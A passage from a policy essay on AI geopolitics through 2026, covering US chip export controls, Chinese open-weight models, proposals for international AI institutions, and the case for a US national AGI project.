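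Supporters can reply that refusing AI would not make a poor country independent. It would still have to buy medicines, machinery and software from abroad, with a less productive economy to pay for them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that mobile phones improved incomes, education and public health in low-income countries, few of which make phones themselves. Buying AI from several suppliers would also make it harder for any one of them to threaten the country.

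The reply is convincing for ordinary uses of AI but less so for hospitals or power grids that depend on a single foreign model. In those cases, it is safer for a country to receive skills and infrastructure than access to a model, because they remain useful if the donor withdraws its support. If Kenya trained engineers using American cloud credits and the United States later withdrew them, Kenya would still have the engineers as long as they had not moved abroad. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India reportedly stayed there.

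## Chip export controls and open-weight models, 2022 to 2026

From 2022 to 2026, the United States restricted foreign access to the chips used to train AI, while governments pledged modest sums to share the technology. Over the same period, developers published the weights of models that came increasingly close to the best closed ones. By 2026, most of the capable open-weight models came from China, the main target of the chip restrictions.

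### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making them. The rule covered chips that reached thresholds for both calculation speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips that exchanged data more slowly. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange threshold, and its new tests covered the A800 and H800.

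In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) describe the chip controls and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT a month later as two shocks to Chinese developers in autumn 2022. Chinese companies saw from ChatGPT what they needed to build, just after the controls had stopped them from buying the best chips for the work.

Some chips reached China through other countries. As Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recounts, Washington extended chip export licensing to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because it feared chips would be diverted to China. Smugglers then began operating in Southeast Asia.

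### The diffusion rule and its exemption for published weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI diffusion rule, which applied worldwide. It sorted countries into three groups and set export limits on model weights as well as chips.

| Group | Advanced chips | Closed weights of the largest models |
|---|---|---|
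| Close allies, such as Japan and Britain | Almost no restrictions | Allowed in secure facilities |
| Most other countries, including India, Israel and Brazil | A cap for each country, and extra checks on large orders | Normally refused, except to companies based in the allied countries |
| Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | Already barred | Barred |

A country in the middle group could import the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. A single company could buy about 1,700 a year without a licence. American cloud companies could exceed the national caps if they met security standards. They still had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States and could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

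The weight controls applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), exporting such weights anywhere would need a licence, which BIS would normally refuse unless an exception applied. By a rough calculation, 50,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, which is typical for training, would need about two months to perform 10^26 calculations, while 1,700 would need nearly five years. A middle-group country could therefore run AI for its hospitals and banks, but training a model of that size in a reasonable time would take much of its national allowance.

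The controls did not apply to published weights, because US export law does not cover technology that anyone may obtain and pass on freely. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the rule, points out that this exempted models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. BIS had concluded that the benefits of publishing weights "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each new best open model would have raised the threshold for control.

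The essay's description of the controls as largely symbolic seems too harsh for January 2025, when American labs had closed models that were ahead of any with published weights. But the exemption for published weights did create an odd incentive to publish. An Indian company that trained a very large model on American-designed chips would have needed a licence to send the weights to a customer in Kenya, but could have posted them online without one, making them available to everyone, including the Chinese army. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that middle-group countries might turn to open models to escape American control.

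The exemption followed a long American tradition of not restricting published information. It also fitted earlier advice from the NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, that the government should collect evidence about open weights and restrict them only if the evidence justified it. But the government gave up little by granting the exemption, since the leading American labs had no plans to publish their best models, and the word "currently" left BIS free to end the exemption later.

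### Monopoly as a policy option, and the turn to exports

Companies never had to comply with the diffusion rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Still, people often call the 2025 announcement a repeal.

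Shortly before the May announcement, Carnegie set out alternatives for the Trump administration. One, which it labelled "American Monopoly", was to require licences for exporting advanced chips to any country, including allies, and refuse nearly all of them. Carnegie advised against this on practical grounds. It argued that American companies would lose foreign customers and would run short of electricity without data centres in countries such as Canada, Norway and Australia. Japan and the Netherlands might also stop helping to keep chip-making equipment out of China, which would let Chinese chipmakers catch up faster.

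None of these objections is based on a duty to share. If Carnegie is right, other countries' best protection against an American monopoly is that the United States needs their electricity, customers and machine tools. This protection helps the Netherlands much more than it helps Kenya.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed selling the whole American "technology stack", from chips to applications, to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, so that they would not turn to rivals. An executive order issued the same day created the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies put together packages of hardware, models and applications, and the government supports the packages it selects with finance and diplomacy. A country that buys a package gets more AI, but it relies on American suppliers for repairs, upgrades and new models.

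The United States also relaxed some controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there licence-free access to advanced chips, citing a May 2025 agreement between the two countries. These chips add computing capacity abroad, but the Emirates got them through a bilateral deal, and a country with less to offer would struggle to get the same terms.

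Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported in June that U.S. officials were hurting the sales effort by improvising decisions about access to advanced models, most notably in restricting foreign use of Anthropic's, and by paying too little attention to China's efforts to spread its open models abroad. Chinese models were also much cheaper.

### The remote-access rule

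Under controls on shipping chips, a Chinese company that could not import H100s could still rent time on them in Malaysia. BIS addressed this in a rule that it filed on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country.

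Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the earlier regulation, puts the annual allowance of about 1,700 H100s at 26.9 million units, so the new threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Training a model with 10^26 calculations on that many chips would take more than ten years. The rule therefore also affects Chinese companies that rent foreign chips for smaller projects or to run finished models for customers.

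The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that they will be diverted to China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor's supplier must get one. This makes it harder for Brazil's hospital group to own machines, relative to using an American provider that can revoke its access.

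The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also commits the country to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The two aims are compatible if adoption means using the technology and not controlling it.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

Early open-weight models were well behind closed ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* averaged results from four tests and gave Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, a score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of V3, which scored 94.1 on a comparable average, almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5.

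DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule, using about $5.6 million of chip time. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a paper explaining the method. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, whose first version had come out four months earlier.

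Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until late 2023, so this is better evidence of a loophole in the first version of the chip controls than of their failure, which many people thought it proved. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls have so far helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. An article in Just Security concedes that controls may buy time but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI once open releases have spread innovation across the world.

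Other Chinese developers followed DeepSeek. Alibaba's Qwen models became a base for other people's models, and Lawfare reported that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model based on Qwen in June 2026. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, reports that within a day Kimi K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for building web pages, which no Chinese model had done before.

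### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published by Sebastian Raschka in December 2026, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on 3 December in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that the best open models have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

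These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The longer estimate is probably more accurate, because developers can train on public test questions or very similar material. In that data, the gap was smallest around the release of R1. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyberattack skill in July 2026.

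Outsiders can also measure only the models they can test. A lab that keeps its strongest model to itself, as Anthropic first did with Claude Mythos Preview, is further ahead than outsiders can tell from its public models.

Open models' lag of less than a year is hard to reconcile with a national monopoly on using good AI. But the newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs might pull further ahead by continuously training their models on user feedback. Developers get little of that feedback when their models run on other people's machines. The newsletter says the long-term outcome depends on economics, since revenue from AI pays for the next round of investment.

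### What a downloader gains and still lacks

If the Brazilian hospital group downloads Kimi K3, it can adapt the model to Portuguese medical records and keep those records on its premises. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can switch off its copy. These gains are substantial, and summit declarations do not come close to guaranteeing them.

However, the hospital needs machines that can run the model. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 trillion bytes. An H100 has 80 billion bytes of memory, so the hospital would need 18 of them just to load the model. Under the rule of November 2026, the supplier would generally need an American licence to send them to a Brazilian buyer. The hospital could instead use a smaller model, which might be good enough for summarising records.

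The hospital would not be able to train a successor either. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* explains that developers who release weights usually hold back some or all of the training recipe. The hospital would have the finished model but not its training data, and even a full recipe would be little use without thousands of chips. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues that compute is now the deciding factor because Chinese and American models are close to parity.

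Lawfare compares this dependence with Ethiopia's experience of Chinese telecom equipment. Ethiopia could no longer do without the network, and it needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. Open weights make a customer less dependent on its supplier, since the hospital could run another developer's model on the same machines. But if the best alternatives all come from one country, the hospital would still depend on that country's government after switching companies.

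### Why companies and governments publish weights

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the clearest statement of a norm of openness in 2024, when he told a Chinese interviewer that open source was more a cultural practice than a commercial one and that it earned the company respect. He also said that DeepSeek lost nothing by open-sourcing its work. His commitment may be sincere, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if publishing began to hurt it.

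Publishing weights also makes commercial sense for a company that is behind. Foreign customers may hesitate to send their data to a server in China, and free weights let them run the model elsewhere. The day after the US government restricted foreign use of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence. According to Lawfare, Z.ai advertised it as a model that any company could download and run regardless of borders.

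American companies opposed a ban on open weights in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter dated 24 July, eight days after the release of Kimi K3. CEPA lists Nvidia, Meta, Dell and IBM among the more than 25 signatories, and says OpenAI added its name a few days later. The letter cites the programmers of the 1980s who shared their code, and credits open-source software with supporting most of the internet. Many of the engineers behind this appeal to a norm of sharing no doubt believe in it, but the norm also suits the signatories, who are in the position of Bostrom's mining company, which already owned the ore. Nvidia sells chips, Dell sells servers and Microsoft rents out data centres, and anyone who downloads a free model needs at least one of these.

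The Chinese government allows open-weight releases for mostly strategic reasons, according to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of compute leaves the country about two years behind the United States, and open release helps offset this. Open release also gives Chinese chipmakers a known model to design for. If Cheung and Wang are right, American chip controls helped produce the open models that now weaken America's hold on AI. The government chooses to allow these releases, since it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* points out.

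The US government reasons similarly. Its 2025 Action Plan said open models had "geostrategic value" because they might become the worldwide standard for business and research. When the government later set up a framework for reviewing the risks of frontier models, it excluded open-weight models. This spares American developers of open models a burden their Chinese competitors don't face, so rivalry explains the decision at least as well as any belief in sharing. If rivalry is what keeps models open, they will stay open only while both governments expect to gain from it.

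One older norm, the freedom to publish technical information, does seem to have restrained the United States. Americans established it long before anyone had open-weight models in mind, and it became part of export law. It now protects a Chinese lab's right to publish to American readers as well as an American professor's right to publish to Chinese ones. Cheung and Wang list the lack of American legal tools for regulating published weights among the things China exploits. Congress could change the law, but until it does, the norm limits what a leading state can keep from others, even when this helps its main rival.

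### The safety objection

Hedlin notes that users can often remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that safety reviews will be ineffective unless the government also bans dangerous models that fail them, including open ones. It acknowledges the common view that such a ban would be unenforceable, because published weights spread worldwide in minutes and only law-abiding Americans would obey.

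Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that penalising them would hand leadership in open models to other countries. The leadership argument does little to address concerns about engineered pandemics. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* responds to such concerns better by questioning whether restricting one company's model controls a dangerous capability or only determines who can get it easily. It cites Anthropic's Mythos, which found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox, and argues that the attempt to restrict this capability did not last long.

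Even a short delay before open models match closed ones can be valuable. If open models acquire a hacking skill four to seven months after closed ones, software companies can use the closed models during that time to find and repair flaws in their products. A similar delay would help much less against a new pathogen, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than fixing software. *Beyond the Binary* recommends tiered release, in which developers and governments choose among degrees of openness according to the risk. Developers could then openly release a model that writes web pages but restrict access to one that could help design a pathogen.

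Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still reduce the danger if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is just before a developer publishes a model. For most of the strongest open models, only the Chinese government has the authority to intervene then.

### Signs that open release is closing

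Meta was once the best-known American advocate of open weights. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta could afford to publish its models because selling access to them was not its business. A year later, writing about superintelligence, he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta nevertheless signed the letter of July 2026 and has published Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal device.

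Alibaba, whose Qwen models did much to spread open weights, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing its weights. According to Bloomberg, the company said the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies became more guarded as their models grew more valuable or more dangerous, as one would expect if they had commercial and safety motives. Under a strong norm of openness, they would have released the weights anyway.

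The Chinese government has also been reconsidering how open the country's models should be. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. Nine days later, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also called for laws and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

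On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, companies would need permission to deploy abroad any model containing restricted technology, but could still serve foreigners through websites, apps and APIs. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft would also ban the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive state data. It quotes analysts who say the controls will not impede technological exchange.

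CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later that month, described the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights. The evidence is still mixed. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after the draft appeared, and even a simplified licence may prove to be a formality. But a government can also refuse a licence. Like the American rules, the draft restricts revocable access less than weights that the customer keeps. Rio de Janeiro could go on using the Qwen model it has already adapted, but its next free upgrade might require approval from Beijing.

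## Proposals for international AI bodies, 2023 to 2026

In mid-2023 the Pope and the UN Secretary-General were among those who called for an AI equivalent of the IAEA, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). They gave few details about how it would work. Researchers have since proposed more detailed designs, which would affect a national monopoly in very different ways. Some would send inspectors into national projects or help other countries use advanced AI. The most ambitious would replace national projects with a single project owned by several countries.

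### Spreading access

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). It would be a partnership between governments and companies, modelled partly on Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poorer countries. The Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and supply it to people whom private developers serve badly, for example because a model handles their language poorly or costs too much.

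An international body that supplied AI to its members would affect a monopoly differently depending on whether it rented models or built its own. If it rented them from American labs, a Brazilian hospital group might get a better price, but the labs could still revoke its access. If it built its own, it would be another frontier developer that did not belong to any one state. Ho and colleagues speculate that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI would make falling behind less dangerous for everyone else. The coalition could also offer its models as a reward to countries that accepted safety rules.

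A model powerful enough to reassure a government is probably also powerful enough to be dangerous. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest restricting transfers of the Collaborative's model weights and perhaps excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. They do not propose a voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide which states to exclude. Companies already spread the use of AI for commercial reasons, so the Collaborative would be most useful if it could guarantee continued supply.

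### Inspectors and a chip treaty

Belfield's International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier projects, check that companies and data centres met them, and promote access to AI's benefits. It would not hold any model weights. Its monitoring would begin with simple checks that companies had published what they promised, and might later include remote checks on chips and visits to data centres. Belfield thinks the agency would be more likely to consist of US allies than to include China.

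The agency's power would come from a Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield compares to the NPT. Members would refuse to export large numbers of the best AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. This might be easier to enforce than nuclear export rules because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. The best chips also go out of date within a few years, so an excluded country could not rely on a stockpile. To catch smugglers, members could keep a register of chips and send each one a signal, since a chip further away than its registered location would take slightly longer to respond.

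Ho and colleagues suggest that governments could also put pressure on countries that stay out by refusing to import their AI, much as they ban flights from countries that lack certification from the international aviation body.

Under these rules, any country that met the standards and could afford to build frontier AI would be allowed to. That would be an improvement on the American diffusion rule of January 2025, under which Washington alone decided each country's group. But the states that make chips and chipmaking equipment would still control the supply. Belfield accepts that critics could call the arrangement unfair, as they do the NPT, because it divides states into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it.

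Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Belfield's answer is to control training, which takes enormous, visible data centres. This is convincing for the very largest models, but less so for models whose weights have already been published. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, objects instead that a single agency would have too broad a task and too many members with competing priorities.

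An international AI body would also take time to develop. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency's founding, and frontier AI changes a great deal in about a year.

### One project with several owners

Three proposals would bring frontier AI development into a shared project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies. Forethought models its project on Intelsat.

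| | MAGIC | Allied partnership | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all countries; the United States and China might lead | The United States, democratic allies and companies, without China | Nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, may join |
| Votes | No rule proposed | The US government decides after consulting the others | In proportion to shares, with 52% for the United States |
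| Weights | Kept in one highly secure facility | Kept by the project, or sent to licensed organisations in member countries | Encrypted and split among the founders, six of whom must agree to unlock them |
| Non-members | No share of the benefits | Kept from the frontier, though rivals might see some safety evidence | Cheap, restricted API access and some shares if they do not train frontier models; otherwise no AI-related trade |
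| How members stop rival projects | A ban on large training runs and export controls on chips | The project gets the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively | A ban on unapproved large training runs; frontier chips for members only |

The MAGIC proposal, by Hausenloy and colleagues, has the strictest ban. It would forbid anyone except MAGIC to train a model with more than about 10^24 calculations, a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed. About 760 H100s, roughly the number that the American remote-access rule of November 2026 treats as significant, could do that many calculations in under six weeks. Members would therefore have to monitor many data centres. They would also have to keep lowering the limit, because developers learn to get the same performance from less computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they have not considered whether the plan is politically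 feasible.

MAGIC's members would share its discoveries. The laboratory would start with scientific and medical discoveries before moving on to general-purpose systems, and it would build a more capable model only after making the last one provably safe.

Belfield compares the allied partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and which gave allies access according to their contributions. The partnership's computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Allies might use the model through an API, or a licensed organisation in each country might receive a copy of the weights, much as a central plant enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody copied the weights or retrained the model for dangerous uses. Allies could complain or leave but could not outvote the United States,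 so the partnership would widen access to frontier AI while leaving the United States in control of it.

Forethought would set the limit for unapproved training at 10^27 calculations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. It would reserve a tenth of the project's shares for countries in good standing, those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. Half of these shares would be split equally among those countries and half by population. If every country in the world qualified, Brazil would get about 0.16% of the project. On a profit of $1 trillion, its share would be $1.6 billion, or about $7 for each Brazilian. A hospital group could use the project's models through an API but would not get the weights.

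### What 52% of the votes can and cannot do

If Forethought's project had 100 shares with one vote each, the United States would have 52 votes, the eight other founders would have 15 between them, countries in good standing would have 10, and later members would have 23. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and major decisions would need two-thirds, or 67 votes.

| Who votes in favour | Votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
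|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52 | Passes | Fails |
| The United States and countries in good standing | 62 | Passes | Fails |
| The United States and all other founders | 67 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48 | Fails | Fails |

The United States can make any ordinary decision alone and can block any decision. To pass a major decision, it needs another 15 votes, exactly the number the other founders hold together. If one founder refuses, it must get the missing votes from other members. Opponents need 34 votes, about 70% of those not held by the United States, to block a major decision it supports.

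Forethought also wants major decisions to require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but its draft treaty omits this condition. With the condition, the United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four could block a decision with only seven or eight votes between them. Without it, the United States could pass a decision with no support from those eight if it won 15 votes elsewhere.

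The draft treaty poses another risk to smaller members because companies may buy shares, but those shares carry no votes. If companies bought 22 of the 23 shares on offer to later members, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 78 votes. That is exactly two-thirds, enough to pass major decisions alone.

The draft's list of major decisions includes releasing a model, publishing its weights, amending the treaty and enforcing it. America's partners could therefore stop it from releasing a model through the project, but the United States could also veto any penalty for breaking the treaty. The list does not mention starting a training run. If that counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could order the project to build a more powerful model even if every other member objected.

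### Consent and capture

A body that could prevent an American monopoly would need a way to overrule the United States, which would then have little reason to join. Forethought tries to solve this by offering Washington most of what it could get alone. It writes that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly it largely controlled. In return for accepting some limits, the United States would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply.

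Allies could also apply pressure by withholding chip-making equipment or starting a rival project, as European countries did with Airbus. Belfield doubts such a threat would be very credible, because Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. Forethought replies that the threat would not need to be very credible, since the United States would be giving up so little. But allies who wanted the United States to give up more would need a more credible threat.

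Even a fair voting rule would not stop a host government from sending soldiers into the data centres, and half of the computing power in Forethought's project would be in the United States. The plan would give every founder kill switches for the data centres and split the encrypted weights among the founders so that none could unlock a model alone. But running a model requires decrypting it, and whoever controls the building might copy it then unless the chips prevented this. The newsletter version of the plan, *An international project to develop AGI*, says the United States might also refuse the kill switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

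Hausenloy and colleagues propose putting MAGIC in a neutral country and mention Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. This would make it harder for the United States to seize MAGIC, but it would also put the world's only advanced AI laboratory within reach of Singapore's government and of any larger country that could threaten Singapore.

The smaller members' bargaining position may also weaken over time. Forethought's treaty is interim, and members would replace it within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members won better terms when they renegotiated, but they had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. AGI might greatly widen the American lead in AI and make allies' chips and engineers less important.

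### Whether to concentrate development

Fewer rivals would mean less pressure to cut corners, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Forethought thinks even a pause of a few months might be hugely valuable. A single project would also have fewer sites to guard.

An allied project would have a better claim to legitimacy than a purely American one, and partners could see more of what it was doing. Belfield adds that it would frighten rivals less, because the United States would struggle to persuade its allies and companies to join a surprise attack without the plan leaking. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and puts the allied one first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It ranks second to a national project on security and last on feasibility, its weakest point. These rankings are one researcher's judgement.

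Forethought claims only relative legitimacy for its plan. The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population, and Forethought admits that the plan would be unjust to most of the rest. It defends the plan as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

Committees could also make a project slow or incompetent. The F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns, and more partners would mean more potential spies. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many research groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than a single laboratory. Belfield estimates that an allied project might reduce the number of frontier efforts from about four to one. If someone then seized the remaining project, or its leaders abused their power, no other developer would be strong enough to oppose them.

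China presents the greatest difficulty. Belfield's partnership would exclude it, and Forethought does not expect the United States to accept it as a founder. But Chinese developers have been publishing models only months behind the best American ones, so a project without China would still have a serious rival. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would try to stay ahead by funding training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would make AGI arrive sooner. China might respond by speeding up too, and the project would then lose the time it was supposed to gain. A project under the United Nations would be more likely to include China, but Forethought thinks it less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

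Forethought's author has become less sure that an international project is desirable at all. In the newsletter version, the author explains that AI may not improve itself as explosively as they once expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

### What governments have said

None of these bodies existed by December 2026. In late November, the UN Secretary-General was still asking countries to establish safeguards (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Some more modest institutions have started work. The 40 experts on a UN scientific panel began their term in February 2026, and China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization that July with 29 signatory countries (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). But the panel's job is to assess AI, so it is closer to an expert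 commission, another of Ho and colleagues' ideas, than to any of the designs above.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a UN meeting in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts at "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. A year later he warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The administration would rather shape other countries' rules by exporting American technology, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. If those exports succeed, the United States will gain much of the influence that an international body could offer without having to share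 decisions with other countries.

China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Beijing risks little by taking this position while American opposition makes such oversight unlikely, so the position is weak evidence of what China would accept in a real negotiation.

There are obstacles besides American opposition. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution affirming the organisation's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and followed objections from both the European Union and the United States, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). This division over where to discuss AI suggests that governments are far from agreeing to build it together.

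The heads of the leading companies have asked for more than the US government wants, but much less than a shared project. At the Security Council in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and a fast system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to evaluate frontier models. An agency like Belfield's could do most of this work, and OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their model weights.

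## The case for a national project and models of a lasting lead, 2024 to 2026

Some researchers were designing AI projects for several countries to own, while others argued that the US government should take control of the most advanced AI. Such a programme could deliberately create a national monopoly, though its best-known advocate would let allies take part. How long the monopoly lasted would depend on whether other countries could catch up.

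### The case for government control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI programme by 2027 or 2028. He expected the arrangement to be more like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing than outright nationalisation. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

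Aschenbrenner presents a national project mainly as a forecast, but he also argues that the alternatives are worse. He expects superintelligence to be the world's most powerful weapon, at least at first, and thinks an elected government should command it for the same reason it commands nuclear weapons. He warns that a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. He also doubts that any private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing its model weights. He argues that competing start-ups have commercial reasons to skip precautions, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety.

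*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a programme, also focuses on espionage. It asserts that every American frontier lab is "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies there. If so, the American lead is already smaller than it appears. The claim supports much tighter security at the labs, but the government could demand that without merging them.

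In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. It wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the Defense Department's highest priority rating. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but it included no specific funding plans, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

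### What the project would share

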